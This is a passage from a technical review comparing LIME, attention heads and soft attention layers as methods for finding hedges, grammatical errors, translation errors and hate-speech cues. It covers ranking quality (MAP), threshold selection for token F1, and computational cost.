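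## How well each method ranks the right tokens

MAP compares the rankings of LIME, attention heads and soft attention without a threshold for how high a score must be to count as positive.

### The 2021 results

Bujel and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base on sentence labels only, for 20 passes through the data, and kept the version that classified the development sentences best. They averaged every result over five random seeds. The LIME and attention head scores came from an ordinary RoBERTa classifier, while the soft attention scores came from classifiers with the added layer. The table gives MAP in percent and includes Rei and Søgaard's soft attention on an LSTM for comparison.

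| Method | FCE | BEA 2019 | CoNLL 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 33.95 | 27.01 | 14.15 |
| Soft attention on an LSTM (2018) | 48.56 | 31.69 | 87.82 |
| LIME | 37.90 | 31.41 | 78.44 |
| Best attention head | 48.04 | 40.55 | 79.82 |
| Soft attention | 48.90 | 35.79 | 20.04 |
| Weighted soft attention | 53.91 | 41.07 | 91.18 |

Weighted soft attention has the highest MAP on all three datasets. It beats the LSTM by 3 to 9 points, and the difference is statistically significant each time. It beats the best attention head by 11 points on hedges and 6 on FCE, but by only half a point on BEA 2019. Bujel and colleagues report neither a significance test for this second comparison nor the spread between seeds, so the BEA 2019 result is best treated as a tie.

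LIME and the best attention head rank hedges almost equally well, but the head is much better at ranking grammatical errors. On both error datasets, the head scores about 14 points above a random order, while LIME scores only about 4 points above it.

To see what these figures mean, suppose every hedged sentence had exactly one hedge cue. A sentence's average precision would be 1 if the cue ranked first and at most 0.5 otherwise. A MAP of 91 would then mean that the cue ranked first in at least 82% of sentences, and LIME's 78 would mean that it did so in at least 57%.

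Plain soft attention is barely better than chance on hedges, because it gives nearly every word in a hedged sentence the same score. This probably happened with all five seeds. If one run had matched weighted soft attention and the other four had been at chance, the average would have been about 30, not 20. On FCE, plain soft attention is slightly better than the best head. Its scores there are also high for most words, but they differ a little, and MAP depends only on their order.

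### Which sentences MAP counts

A random token order gets a high MAP on CoNLL 2010, which suggests that the MAP calculation excludes sentences without gold tokens. Bujel and colleagues don't state how they treat these sentences, but their results rule out the alternatives.

The test sentences without a hedge, 84.2% of the total, cannot have been counted as 0 or as 1 in the reported scores. Counting them as 0 would limit every method to at most 15.8, but weighted soft attention scores 91.18. A random order scores 14.15, which rules out counting them as 1 because the lowest possible score would then be 84.2. The scores also cannot come from a single ranking of all tokens in the test set, since a random order would then score about 0.83, the base rate.

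In *Translation Error Detection as Rationale Extraction*, Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras (2021) also consider their own ranking measures undefined for a sentence whose words are all correct.

The CoNLL 2010 column therefore measures how well a method finds the hedge in a sentence known to contain one. It leaves out unhedged sentences, where the attention heads produce false positives that soft attention avoids.

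### What a tagger and a word count achieve

Rei and Søgaard also measured the MAP of a tagger trained directly on token labels, which gives an approximate upper limit, and of a word count that uses no neural network. They tested both on hedges, FCE errors, and positive and negative phrases in tweets.

| Method | CoNLL 2010 | FCE | Tweets, negative | Tweets, positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagger trained on token labels | 96.54 | 59.13 | 67.70 | 67.41 |
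| Soft attention | 87.86 | 47.79 | 54.37 | 56.45 |
| Gradients, same network | 80.38 | 44.52 | 50.96 | 53.89 |
| Gradients, LSTM without attention | 77.90 | 46.12 | 43.02 | 49.06 |
| Word count | 81.78 | 37.75 | 44.15 | 47.64 |

Weighted soft attention on RoBERTa scores within about 5 points of the tagger on both hedges and FCE. But the tagger is an LSTM, and RoBERTa trained on token labels would probably score higher, which would widen the gap.

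For every word and every sequence of two or three words, the word count computes the share of occurrences that are in positive sentences. If "may" occurred 200 times in the training data, 190 of them in hedged sentences, its share would be 0.95. A word's score is the geometric mean of the shares of all the sequences in the sentence that include it.

On hedges, this count has a higher MAP (81.78) than LIME (78.44) or the best attention head (79.82) on RoBERTa. On FCE, its MAP is almost the same as LIME's. The count doesn't use a classifier, so a method can reach a MAP of 80 on hedges without revealing anything about how the classifier works. Only weighted soft attention and the LSTM's soft attention clearly beat the count on hedges.

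The gradient method sets the target label to negative and measures how much the loss would change if a word's vector changed slightly. A word with a large gradient would have to change a lot to make the sentence negative. In the network with soft attention, the attention scores had a MAP 3 to 7 points higher than the gradients did on all four tests.

### Two ways in which the 2021 comparison is unequal

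Some of weighted soft attention's lead may come from its training, so the lead doesn't prove that it is the best way to explain a given classifier. Its scores come from a network trained with two extra losses designed to make them resemble token labels, while LIME and the heads score the tokens of a different network. Running LIME on the network with the soft attention layer would separate the effect of the training from that of the scoring method, but Bujel and colleagues didn't do this. The closest evidence is Rei and Søgaard's comparison with gradients, where both sets of scores came from the same network and soft attention still did better.

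The other inequality favours the attention heads, because choosing the best of the 144 required gold token labels. LIME's ranking needed none, and weighted soft attention needed them only to choose β. The half-point gap on BEA 2019 is therefore between weighted soft attention, which needs hardly any token labels, and the best single head, which was chosen using them.

Someone without gold tokens would need another way to find a good head. In *CometKiwi* (2022), a system for judging machine translations learns a coefficient for each head during training. These coefficients can help find heads that do well in validation, which is useful for language pairs without their own training data. The final system averaged the scores of several heads and layers.

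### Translation errors

Quality estimation predicts how good a machine translation is without comparing it to a correct translation. The model reads the original sentence and the translation and produces a score. If the score depends on translation errors, a method for scoring tokens should be able to find those errors, much as it finds grammatical errors in learners' sentences.

Fomicheva and colleagues tested this with XLM-RoBERTa-base, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, on translations into English. They trained one version on human quality ratings and another on the share of words that professional translators had to correct. The corrected words were the gold tokens. They applied attention and LIME to the same model, so this comparison avoids the main problem with the 2021 one. For attention, they averaged the heads of one layer, which they chose using development data. Choosing the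 layer this way gives attention an advantage, but a much smaller one than picking from 144 heads.

The table shows average precision over all sentences with at least one error:

| Source language | Model trained on | Random | LIME | Attention | Tagger trained on token labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian | ratings | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Romanian | corrections | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
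| Estonian | ratings | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Estonian | corrections | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Nepali | ratings | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Nepali | corrections | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.89 |

Attention beats LIME in every row, by a wide margin on Romanian and a narrow one on Estonian. In Estonian sentences, however, LIME was slightly better at getting the top word right. With the model trained on ratings, LIME's highest-scoring word was a translation error in 54% of sentences, compared with 45% for attention. Random scores are high for Nepali because 65% of the words in the translations needed correcting.

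These gold tokens are imprecise because fixing one error can require changes to several correct words, which an automatic alignment then marks as errors. *The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation* (Fomicheva, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2021) used better gold tokens for a competition between six teams. Annotators rated each translation and highlighted the words that explained their rating. A word counted as gold if most annotators highlighted it. The main track didn't allow training on human word labels.

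The table compares several systems by their average precision on the words of the translation. It covers only sentences with highlighted words.

| System | Estonian to English | Romanian to English | Russian to German | German to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICT-Kyoto: attention trained on artificial word labels | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| IST-Unbabel: attention | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
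| CLIP-UMD: LIME averaged with another model | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| LIME alone | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Random order | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.29 |

The two attention-based systems had the best overall results in the main track. IST-Unbabel also tried gradients and methods that hide words, and found that attention worked best. The team improved its results by multiplying each attention weight by the length of the token's value vector, which lowers the score of a token with a high weight but little effect.

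IST-Unbabel and the LIME baseline used different quality estimation models, but this probably doesn't explain the gap. On Romanian, both models' predictions had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ratings, yet attention had an average precision of 0.78 and LIME 0.52. On German to Chinese, both models were poor, with correlations of 0.33 and 0.34, and attention still did much better than LIME.

LIME did worse than a random order on the last two language pairs. The organisers provided no training data for these pairs, so the models had learned to judge translations in other languages. This may have made LIME's rankings worse, although attention remained useful on the same pairs.

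NICT-Kyoto, which leads, differs in that it trained its attention weights to predict word labels. The team created these labels automatically by comparing machine translations with human ones. This training improved the scores most on the pairs without training data. When approximate token labels are easy to get, training attention on them may help more than finding a better way to read untrained weights.

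### Sentence pairs

The main evidence for LIME comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For example, "Children smiling and waving at a camera" contradicts "The kids are frowning".

Thorne, Christodoulopoulos and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Token-Level Explanations for Natural Language Inference*, compared LIME with attention weights from the same LSTM classifier. They used e-SNLI, a dataset in which annotators highlighted the words that explain each label. They ran LIME once on the premise and once on the hypothesis. The table gives F1 in percent because they didn't report MAP. The figures for highlighting every token follow from the base rates of highlighted tokens, 18.5% and 35.2%.

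| Method | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Every token | 31.2 | 52.1 |
| Attention | 19.56 | 39.89 |
| Attention with three extra losses | 22.18 | 57.78 |
| Anchors | 27.14 | 58.03 |
| LIME | 53.72 | 61.58 |
| Tagger trained on token labels | 55.70 | 65.41 |

LIME ranks the right tokens far better than attention does on both sentences, and about as well as the tagger. The tagger is a weak standard here because it mostly learned to highlight common words such as "man" and "dog".

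Attention's ranking of premise words was close to random, so a poor threshold alone doesn't explain its low F1. Of the premise words it highlighted, 20.0% were gold, compared with 18.5% of all premise words. On both sentences, highlighting every word would have given a higher F1 than attention did.

The three extra losses made attention much better on hypotheses. Two are adapted from Rei and Søgaard's losses for the lowest and highest scores. The third penalises weights that are spread evenly over many words, so it has the same purpose as the exponent β in weighted soft attention. F1 on hypotheses was 40% without the extra losses, 46% with the penalty alone, 51% with the other two, and 58% with all three. On premises, all three raised F1 by less than 3 points.

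Thorne and colleagues suggest that such losses work less well when the label is less closely tied to individual words. Their LSTM reads the premise and hypothesis separately, so the vector for a premise word such as "smiling" contains no information about the hypothesis, even though the word's importance depends on whether the hypothesis mentions frowning.

The losses may also be part of the problem. Annotators highlighted no premise words for neutral pairs, so for these pairs the loss for the highest weight is meant to push all premise weights towards 0. But in the printed formula, this loss applies to weights that sum to one. The highest weight is then lowest when the weights are spread evenly, which the other penalty discourages. Neutral pairs make up about a third of the dataset, so the two losses would often conflict.

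The classifier's design could also make its attention weights uninformative. According to the printed formula, the classifier computes the label from the final word's vector in each sentence, multiplied by that word's attention weight. If the code does the same, the other words' weights affect the label only slightly, so training does little to make them match the evidence. LIME doesn't have this problem because it measures each word's effect on the output directly.

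These results are therefore weak evidence about attention in a transformer, which processes both sentences together. Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, trained BERT on the same dataset, using human explanations to guide its attention. Guiding three heads in the last layer worked best. They report that the attention weights then matched earlier systems built to predict the words in the explanations. Attention can find the right words in sentence pairs, at least when it is trained on human explanations. The experiment doesn't show how well BERT's attention would find them if the model were trained only on the labels for sentence pairs.

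### Newer results on hate speech

*Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (Qureshi, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compares LIME and attention on two datasets with words marked by people: HateXplain, which contains English posts, and BullySent, which contains posts that mix Hindi and English. The table shows token F1 when taking a fixed number of top words and when taking all words above a threshold.

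| Method | HateXplain, top words | HateXplain, threshold | BullySent, top words | BullySent, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Attention | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

Attention ranks the right tokens far better than LIME does on English, but far worse on posts that mix Hindi and English. Qureshi and colleagues suggest that hiding words, as LIME does, captures cues in this mixed text better than attention or gradients do.

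The training procedure is another possible explanation. Each method had its own model, trained with a loss that rewarded agreement between that method's scores and the human marks. This loss had a weight of 5 on HateXplain, the English dataset, but only 0.05 on BullySent. Attention's high F1 on English may therefore be largely the result of direct training on the human marks. The models also differed, with RoBERTa-base used for English and XLM-RoBERTa-base for the mixed posts.

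LIME was at a disadvantage on both datasets because Qureshi and colleagues used only 128 copies of each text to save time, compared with 5,000 in the 2021 study. Using so few copies makes LIME's scores much noisier. The paper is also inconsistent. According to its appendix, attention agrees best with the human marks on both datasets and LIME agrees least, but the main text supports the table. The result for BullySent therefore needs confirmation.

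Other evidence suggests that LIME is weak on HateXplain. LIME did worse than averaged attention in Mihaila's tests of ExpNet, which used a classifier trained on labels alone. Mihaila and colleagues report that replacing masked words with fluent text raised LIME's ROC-AUC on this dataset by 87%. Since ROC-AUC can't exceed 1, ordinary LIME must have scored below 0.54, close to chance. The doubts about their LIME settings in the grammar tests may apply here too.

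Their results also show that the choice of measure can change which method comes first. On film reviews, LIME with fluent copies had a slightly higher ROC-AUC than integrated gradients (0.681 against 0.665). But integrated gradients had a larger area under the precision-recall curve, which, like MAP, depends more on the top of the ranking than ROC-AUC does. Mihaila and colleagues explain that gradients pick out single words such as "bad", whereas fluent rewriting changes whole phrases and spreads the scores over them.

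None of these newer studies includes a soft attention layer trained only on labels for whole texts, and their classifiers are about the size of RoBERTa-base, so they don't show whether weighted soft attention would keep its lead on a larger model.

### Why the order depends on the task

LIME tends to do well when removing the gold tokens changes the label. Removing hedges usually changes it, and so does removing "frowning" from the hypothesis about the children, which then no longer contradicts the premise. In learners' sentences and translations, removing a wrong word often leaves another error. LIME's ranking is close to random on both grammar datasets and, with the model trained on ratings, on Romanian translations.

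Two results don't fit this account. LIME is nearly as good as attention on Estonian translations, which contain errors too. LIME also does poorly on English hate speech, although removing an insult should often change the label. Redundant insults or the problems with the tests could explain this, but no experiment has tested either explanation.

Attention has an advantage when a word is evidence only in context, as Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras argue for translation errors. Attention weights come from vectors that contain information about the surrounding words, while LIME can only test the effect of removing a word. Hedge cues depend less on context, which is why a word count does so well on them.

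A likely reason LIME did better than attention on e-SNLI is that the LSTM processed the premise and hypothesis separately, so its attention weights had less information about how the two were related. Having two input sentences doesn't alone explain the result, because translation models also read a pair of sentences, and attention does better than LIME there.

Weighted soft attention combines contextual vectors with training that pushes its scores towards the form of token labels. This would explain why it ranks tokens better than the other methods for both hedges and errors in single sentences. However, it ranked the words of long film reviews almost at random.

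## Setting the threshold that turns scores into labels

A ranking is enough to compute MAP, but a user needs to know which words to look at. On CoNLL 2010, LIME and the best attention head have almost the same MAP, but once a threshold turns their scores into labels, LIME has a token F1 of 57% and the head has 26%.

### Which scores have a natural cut-off

A LIME score of zero means a word has no effect on the output, but LIME has no rule for how large an effect must be before a word counts as evidence, and redundant cues can have very low scores. An attention head's weights have no natural cut-off either, because they tend to shrink as sentences get longer. For both methods, Bujel and colleagues tried different thresholds on the development set and kept the one with the highest token F1.

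The soft attention layer's two extra losses push its scores towards 0 and 1, so Bujel and colleagues used 0.5 as the threshold without tuning it. The table shows the token F1, in percent, for each threshold. The first row is calculated from the base rates.

| Method | CoNLL 2010: threshold | F1 | FCE: threshold | F1 | BEA 2019: threshold | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every token highlighted | – | 1.6 | – | 26.3 | – | 18.3 |
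| LIME | 0.200 | 57.14 | 0.001 | 24.60 | 0.010 | 2.09 |
| Best attention head | 0.320 | 25.64 | 0.080 | 24.34 | 0.080 | 19.69 |
| Soft attention on an LSTM (2018) | 0.5 | 72.42 | 0.5 | 28.73 | 0.5 | 18.53 |
| Soft attention | 0.5 | 8.45 | 0.5 | 32.16 | 0.5 | 22.92 |
| Weighted soft attention | 0.5 | 67.28 | 0.5 | 33.31 | 0.5 | 24.35 |

LIME's threshold for detecting hedges is 200 times its threshold for detecting errors in FCE, so a value that works for one task can be useless for another. Tuning the threshold requires token labels, and Bujel and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out truly zero-shot use of LIME and the attention heads.

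### One hedged sentence under each threshold

The sentence about Th17 cells has 36 tokens, including punctuation, and two of them are gold: "may" and "seems".

| Method | Highest scores | Highlighted | Average precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | may 0.54, to 0.15, seems 0.12, not 0.09 | may | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Best attention head | seems 0.37, may 0.17, full stop 0.06 | seems | 1.00 | 0.67 |
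| Soft attention | 0.99 for everything but the full stop | 35 tokens | – | 0.11 |
| Weighted soft attention | may 0.99, seems 0.99, not 0.94 | may, seems, not | 1.00 | 0.80 |

LIME ranks "to" above "seems", so no threshold can select only the two cues, "may" and "seems". A threshold of about 0.10 gives the best result, 0.80, and highlights "to" as well as both cues.

The attention head ranks both cues first. Any threshold between 0.06 and 0.17 would have given it a perfect F1, but the tuned threshold of 0.32 removes "may". Weighted soft attention also ranks both cues first, but its threshold is too low. A threshold of 0.95 would have removed "not".

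### Why a good ranking of hedges gives the attention head a poor F1

The head's threshold is so high because the head also gives large weights to words in sentences without a hedge, such as "shown" in the sentence about Th2 cells. If each of the 790 hedged test sentences contained one hedge, the head always ranked it first, and the threshold let through the top token of every sentence, the head would find all 790 hedges but also highlight one word in each of the 4,213 unhedged sentences. Despite the perfect ranking, its precision would be 16% and its F1 27%, compared with an actual F1 of 25.64%.

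A simple remedy, which needs no token labels, is to highlight words only in sentences that the classifier labels uncertain. RoBERTa finds 88.6% of the uncertain sentences, and 84.9% of the sentences it labels uncertain are in fact uncertain. In the idealised example, this restriction would raise F1 from 27% to 87%. Bujel and colleagues don't report results with it, so the real gain is unknown, but their F1 for the head probably understates how useful the head would be in practice. Training the soft attention layer has a similar effect, because it pushes every score in a negative sentence towards 0.

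### Comparison with highlighting every token

*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that if scores contain no information, labeling everything positive maximizes expected F1, whatever the base rate. Highlighting every token is therefore a better baseline than highlighting a random half.

On FCE, LIME and the attention head both score below this baseline, even though the head ranks errors much better than chance. A low enough threshold would have highlighted every token and scored 26.3%, so the tuned thresholds were not the best ones for the test set, possibly because the search didn't go low enough. LIME scores can be negative, so highlighting every token would require a threshold below zero.

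LIME's result on BEA 2019 is stranger. It found only 1.13% of the errors, with a precision of 13.49%, so it highlighted fewer than one token in a hundred although one in ten was an error. Its MAP there was slightly better than chance, so the ranking doesn't explain an F1 of 2.09%. The development sentences came from the training data, which has no writing by native speakers, but it is hard to see how that could make so much difference. The low F1 therefore suggests a failed threshold more than a useless method.

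Weighted soft attention beats the baseline on both error datasets, by 7 points on FCE and 6 on BEA 2019. Its recall is about 85% on each, but its precision is only 21% on FCE and 14% on BEA 2019. Together with the base rates, these figures imply that it highlights about 62% of all tokens in FCE and 61% in BEA 2019.

Most of its lead over the baseline probably comes from identifying which sentences contain errors rather than which words are wrong. Plain soft attention, which highlighted every word of the printed FCE sentence, has an F1 only about one point lower on each dataset. Its token recall on FCE is 85.4% and its sentence recall is 84.4%, roughly as expected if it highlighted nearly every word of the sentences it classified as incorrect. The pattern is the same for hedges in CoNLL 2010, where plain soft attention has an F1 of 8.45%. Highlighting every word of each sentence labelled uncertain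 would give about 8.6%, if hedged sentences are of average length.

A user who cares more about precision might even prefer the attention head. F0.5, the usual measure for grammatical errors, can be calculated from the published precision and recall:

| Method | FCE: precision | Recall | F0.5 | BEA 2019: precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every token | 15.1 | 100 | 18.2 | 10.1 | 100 | 12.3 |
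| Best attention head | 26.7 | 22.4 | 25.7 | 18.5 | 21.1 | 18.9 |
| Weighted soft attention | 20.8 | 85.4 | 24.5 | 14.2 | 85.5 | 17.0 |

The attention head is now ahead on both datasets, but weighted soft attention ranks tokens better and might overtake it with a higher threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, soft attention is a poor choice for giving feedback to learners, because about four in five of the words it highlights as errors are actually correct.

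Bujel and colleagues used F0.5 on long documents to show that a model can get a higher F1 by highlighting nearly everything. On the FCE essays, weighted soft attention on Longformer did this and had a higher F1 than the sentence-by-sentence model (24.8% against 21.1%), but a lower F0.5 (17.6% against 23.2%).

### What a score of 0.5 means

Calibrated scores can be read as probabilities, so 70% of the tokens with a score of 0.7 are gold, and at least half of the tokens above 0.5 are. For weighted soft attention, 21% of the tokens above 0.5 are gold on FCE and 14% on BEA 2019, so its scores are far from calibrated on errors.

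This isn't surprising, since the two extra losses act only on the lowest and highest scores in each sentence, and where the others end up depends on the network. On FCE, the LSTM of Rei and Søgaard had 28% precision and 30% recall at the same threshold of 0.5, which means it highlighted about 16% of the tokens. RoBERTa with weighted soft attention highlighted almost four times as many.

The threshold may also explain why weighted soft attention has an F1 on hedges 5 points lower than the 2018 LSTM's, even though it ranks them better. Bujel and colleagues suggest that the best decision boundary is hard for the model to learn. Its precision is 59% and its recall 79%, compared with the 77% and 70% that Rei and Søgaard reported for the LSTM. RoBERTa finds more of the hedges but has more false positives, such as "not" in the example. A threshold above 0.5 might raise its F1 above the LSTM's, but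 finding the right value would require some token labels.

Commercially used error detectors have the same problem. In *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tested XCOMET-XL, a model trained to mark errors in translations. On translated Wikipedia texts, its default labels had an F1 of 0.45, lower than the 0.50 that random scores reached with the best threshold. F1 rose to 0.55 when they used the model's error probabilities as scores and chose the best threshold. They chose it using the test labels, so 0.55 is an upper limit.

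However, a better threshold can't make up for uninformative scores. Sarti and colleagues also tried to detect errors from how widely a translation model spreads its attention. Even with the best threshold, the F1 was at most 0.01 above that of random scores on all three datasets.

### The best threshold for F1 is half the best F1

Let $a$ be the number of gold tokens, $c$ the number of highlighted tokens and $tp$ the number of tokens that are both. Then

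$$F_1=\frac{2\,tp}{a+c}$$

Suppose that one more token has a probability $s$ of being gold. Highlighting it adds $2s$ to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. With many tokens, this raises the fraction only if $2s$ is greater than the current F1, so a token is worth highlighting when

$$s \ge \frac{F^*}{2}$$

where $F^*$ is the highest F1 that any threshold can reach. Lipton and colleagues prove this for calibrated probabilities. Since F1 can't exceed 1, the best threshold is never above 0.5, and it equals 0.5 only for a perfect model. The same reasoning gives a stricter threshold for F0.5, namely 0.8 times the best F0.5.

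If the scores of weighted soft attention were calibrated and its published F1 were the best possible, the right thresholds would be about 0.34 on CoNLL 2010, 0.17 on FCE and 0.12 on BEA 2019. Using these values on the real scores would be a mistake, because the layer already highlights too many tokens on FCE and BEA 2019, and a lower threshold would highlight even more.

The rule is still useful for uncalibrated scores if it is applied to the measured share of gold tokens instead of the score. On FCE, the best F1 is at least 33.3%, so a group of tokens is worth highlighting only if at least half of that, 16.7%, are gold. By calculation, about 6% of the tokens that score below 0.5 are gold, so leaving them out is right on the whole. Of the tokens above 0.5, 21% are gold, but the share is probably lower just above the threshold. If it is below 16.7% there, the threshold should be higher.

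The rule also means that maximizing F1 makes a poor model highlight more tokens, because the threshold falls as $F^*$ falls. Lipton and colleagues saw an extreme case when they assigned 26,853 subject headings to biomedical articles, with a separate threshold for each heading. Their system had almost no information for predicting some rare headings, such as "Platypus", and it assigned several of these to more than a third of the test articles.

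### Top-K and other rules that adapt to the sentence

Instead of setting a threshold, many studies highlight the K highest-scoring tokens. This avoids the problem of scale, since only the order of scores within a sentence matters. But it highlights the same number of tokens whether a sentence contains one hedge, five or none.

Choosing K usually requires token labels too. Mihaila set it to the average number of marked words, and Bujel and colleagues based it on the share of gold tokens when they tested Longformer's attention. K can also vary with text length. *Precedent-Informed Reasoning* (2026) scores tokens in language models' reasoning and by default keeps those at or above the 80th percentile, or roughly the top fifth. That cutoff would suit FCE, where 15% of tokens are gold. On CoNLL 2010, where less than 1% are gold, it would limit even a perfect ranking to an F1 of 8%.

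Qureshi and colleagues compared top-K with thresholds for four methods on two hate speech datasets, and neither was consistently better. On the English posts, thresholds gave a higher token F1 for three of the methods. Integrated gradients, for example, rose from 0.39 to 0.44. The exception was gradient times input, which fell from 0.38 to 0.35. On the posts that mix Hindi and English, top-K was better for all four. They tried no thresholds between 0.1 and 0.5, so they could easily have missed a better one.

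Other rules adapt to the scores in each sentence. Rei and Søgaard needed such a rule because the size of their gradient scores varies with the sentence's length and predicted label. They highlighted a token if its score was more than 1.5 standard deviations above the sentence's mean.

*Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) proposed highlighting peaks, which are tokens that score above the sentence's mean and higher than both neighbours. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens argue that neighbouring tokens with high scores often belong to the same signal, so highlighting one of them is enough. The table applies these rules to the printed scores for the Th17 sentence.

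| Rule | LIME | Best attention head | Weighted soft attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold from the 2021 study | may | seems | may, seems, not |
| Top two tokens | may, to | seems, may | may, seems |
| 1.5 standard deviations above the mean | may | seems, may | may, seems, not |
| Peaks above the mean | may, to, is, the, the | seems, may | may, seems, that |

Three of the rules would have found both cues in the head's scores, whereas the tuned threshold missed one. With LIME's scores, the peak rule misses "seems" because the next word, "to", scores slightly higher. It also selects "is" and two instances of "the", whose scores of 0.05 and 0.06 are just above the mean.

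All of these adaptive rules compare tokens only with others in the same sentence, so they highlight tokens in almost every sentence, even when none are relevant. For example, with the head's scores, the outlier rule selects "shown" in the unhedged sentence. On the whole hedging test set, Rei and Søgaard's gradients ranked hedges well but had a precision of 9% and an F1 of 16%, much like the attention head on RoBERTa. Restricting the highlights to sentences with a positive label would help here too.

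A later paper, *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2024), tests other minimum heights for the peaks on e-SNLI, where annotators highlighted about four words per sentence pair. LIME selected 5.3 tokens on average when peaks had to exceed the mean score, 2.2 when they had to exceed it by one standard deviation, and 1.2 when they had to exceed it by two standard deviations. It selected 3.6 when the minimum was the mean of the positive scores alone, which is the threshold the paper recommends.

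They also devised a check that needs no token labels. They shuffled each method's scores within a sentence, applied the same rule to the shuffled scores and measured how much the two selections agreed. A rule that highlights too many tokens produces high agreement even with shuffled scores, so agreement between two different methods should be higher than this. With the ordinary mean as the threshold, two gradient methods failed the test, but all six methods passed with the mean of the positive scores. Methods that pass have something in common, but they could still agree on the wrong words.

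Another approach uses the classifier's output to set the number of tokens. In *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) masked the highest-scoring token, then the top two, and so on up to a limit, which was 20% of the text on three of their four datasets. They kept the number of masked tokens that changed the classifier's output most. For the Th17 sentence, this method would probably select three tokens from LIME's ranking, because both cues are masked only when the top three tokens are.

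This rule is designed for faithfulness, so the selected words needn't match what annotators would mark. Someone still has to choose the upper limit, and the selection may often end up close to it because masking more words tends to change the output more.

### Using a small labelled set

Even a few token labels can help set a threshold, but how many are needed depends on the base rate. A random sample of 100 sentences with 25 tokens each would contain about 380 gold tokens at FCE's base rate and about 20 at CoNLL 2010's. A threshold based on 20 hedges could change considerably if a few of them were different.

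Lipton and colleagues describe a related trap, which they call a winner's curse. Suppose the scores are useless, so that highlighting everything is best. In a small sample, the top-scoring token may happen to be gold, and a very high threshold then looks better than it is. The chance of this doesn't shrink with more labels until their number $n$ reaches roughly

$$n=\frac{1-b}{b^2}$$

where $b$ is the base rate. This comes to 37 tokens for FCE, 89 for BEA 2019 and about 14,400 for CoNLL 2010, or nearly 600 sentences of 25 tokens. Informative scores are less vulnerable, but rare evidence clearly calls for a much larger sample.

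Token labels can be used to train a model as well as to set a threshold. In *Weakly- and Semi-supervised Evidence Extraction*, Pruthi, Dhingra and colleagues (2020) compared the two uses on film reviews and on news sentences containing propaganda. They first highlighted the tokens with the highest attention, setting the number of tokens to match the share of gold tokens in the development set, and got an F1 of 28% on the reviews and 27% on the propaganda. A BERT model trained on both text labels and token labels reached 46% and 41%. The review result used 1,200 reviews with marked evidence, but just over 100 were enough to do significantly better than the best method trained without token labels.

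If the goal is only to find the words a human would mark, training on 100 labelled texts is therefore likely to work better than using them to tune a threshold. Training is less suitable for checking which words a classifier relies on. Pruthi and colleagues give the example of "horror", which predicts a bad review because horror films tend to get low ratings. No expert would mark the word as evidence, so a model trained on experts' marks would learn to leave it out, even if the classifier relied on it.

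### Choosing and checking a threshold

These results suggest the following procedure:

1. Choose the measure to suit the purpose, such as F0.5 for feedback to learners.
2. Highlight tokens only in sentences to which the classifier gives the positive label.
3. Label tokens in a sample of the texts on which the method will be used. Sarti and colleagues recommend such a sample for any fair comparison, and also advise using several annotators. If evidence is rare, draw the sample from sentences with a positive label. On CoNLL 2010, 100 of these would contain at least 85 hedges on average, instead of about 20. The estimate of recall will then leave out evidence in sentences that the classifier missed.
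4. Try every distinct score as a threshold, including one low enough to highlight everything. Prefer a threshold whose neighbours do about as well, since an isolated peak is probably luck.
5. Look at the tokens just above the chosen threshold. If F1 is the measure, the share of gold tokens among them should be about half the best F1. If it is much lower, the threshold should be higher.
6. Measure precision, recall and the share of highlighted tokens on sentences that played no part in the choice. Compare the result with highlighting every token, and with highlighting every token in the sentences labelled positive. The second baseline is harder to beat, and it shows whether the scores add anything to the sentence label.

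Without token labels, reasonable starting points are a threshold of 0.5 for a soft attention layer and the outlier rule for LIME or an attention head. The main warning sign is then the share of tokens highlighted. If a method marks 60% of the words as errors in essays by fairly competent writers, the threshold is too low. If a person will read the output, it may be better not to set a threshold. Sarti and colleagues suggest showing translators the continuous scores, for instance as highlights of different strength, so that a word at 0.51 doesn't look as certain as one at 0.99.

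## What each method costs in computation and annotation

Almost all the work in LIME is running the model, which has to be repeated for every explanation. The soft attention layer has to be trained once, and identifying the best attention head requires token labels.

### Model runs per explanation

By default, LIME runs the classifier on 5,000 altered copies of each sentence. Explaining a million sentences therefore takes five billion runs, compared with one million to classify them.

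Attention heads need no extra runs of the classifier, which computes their weights whenever it labels a text. But the software has to store the weights, and fast implementations such as FlashAttention don't keep the whole matrix. RoBERTa-base has 144 heads, which produce 38 million weights on a text of 512 tokens, or only about 75 megabytes at two bytes each. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, and on a text of 8,000 tokens their weights would take about 130 gigabytes, more than most graphics cards can hold.

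The soft attention layer also produces its scores during the classifier's normal run. With the layer sizes used in the 2021 study, it adds about 308,000 parameters to RoBERTa's 125 million, so the extra computation is negligible.

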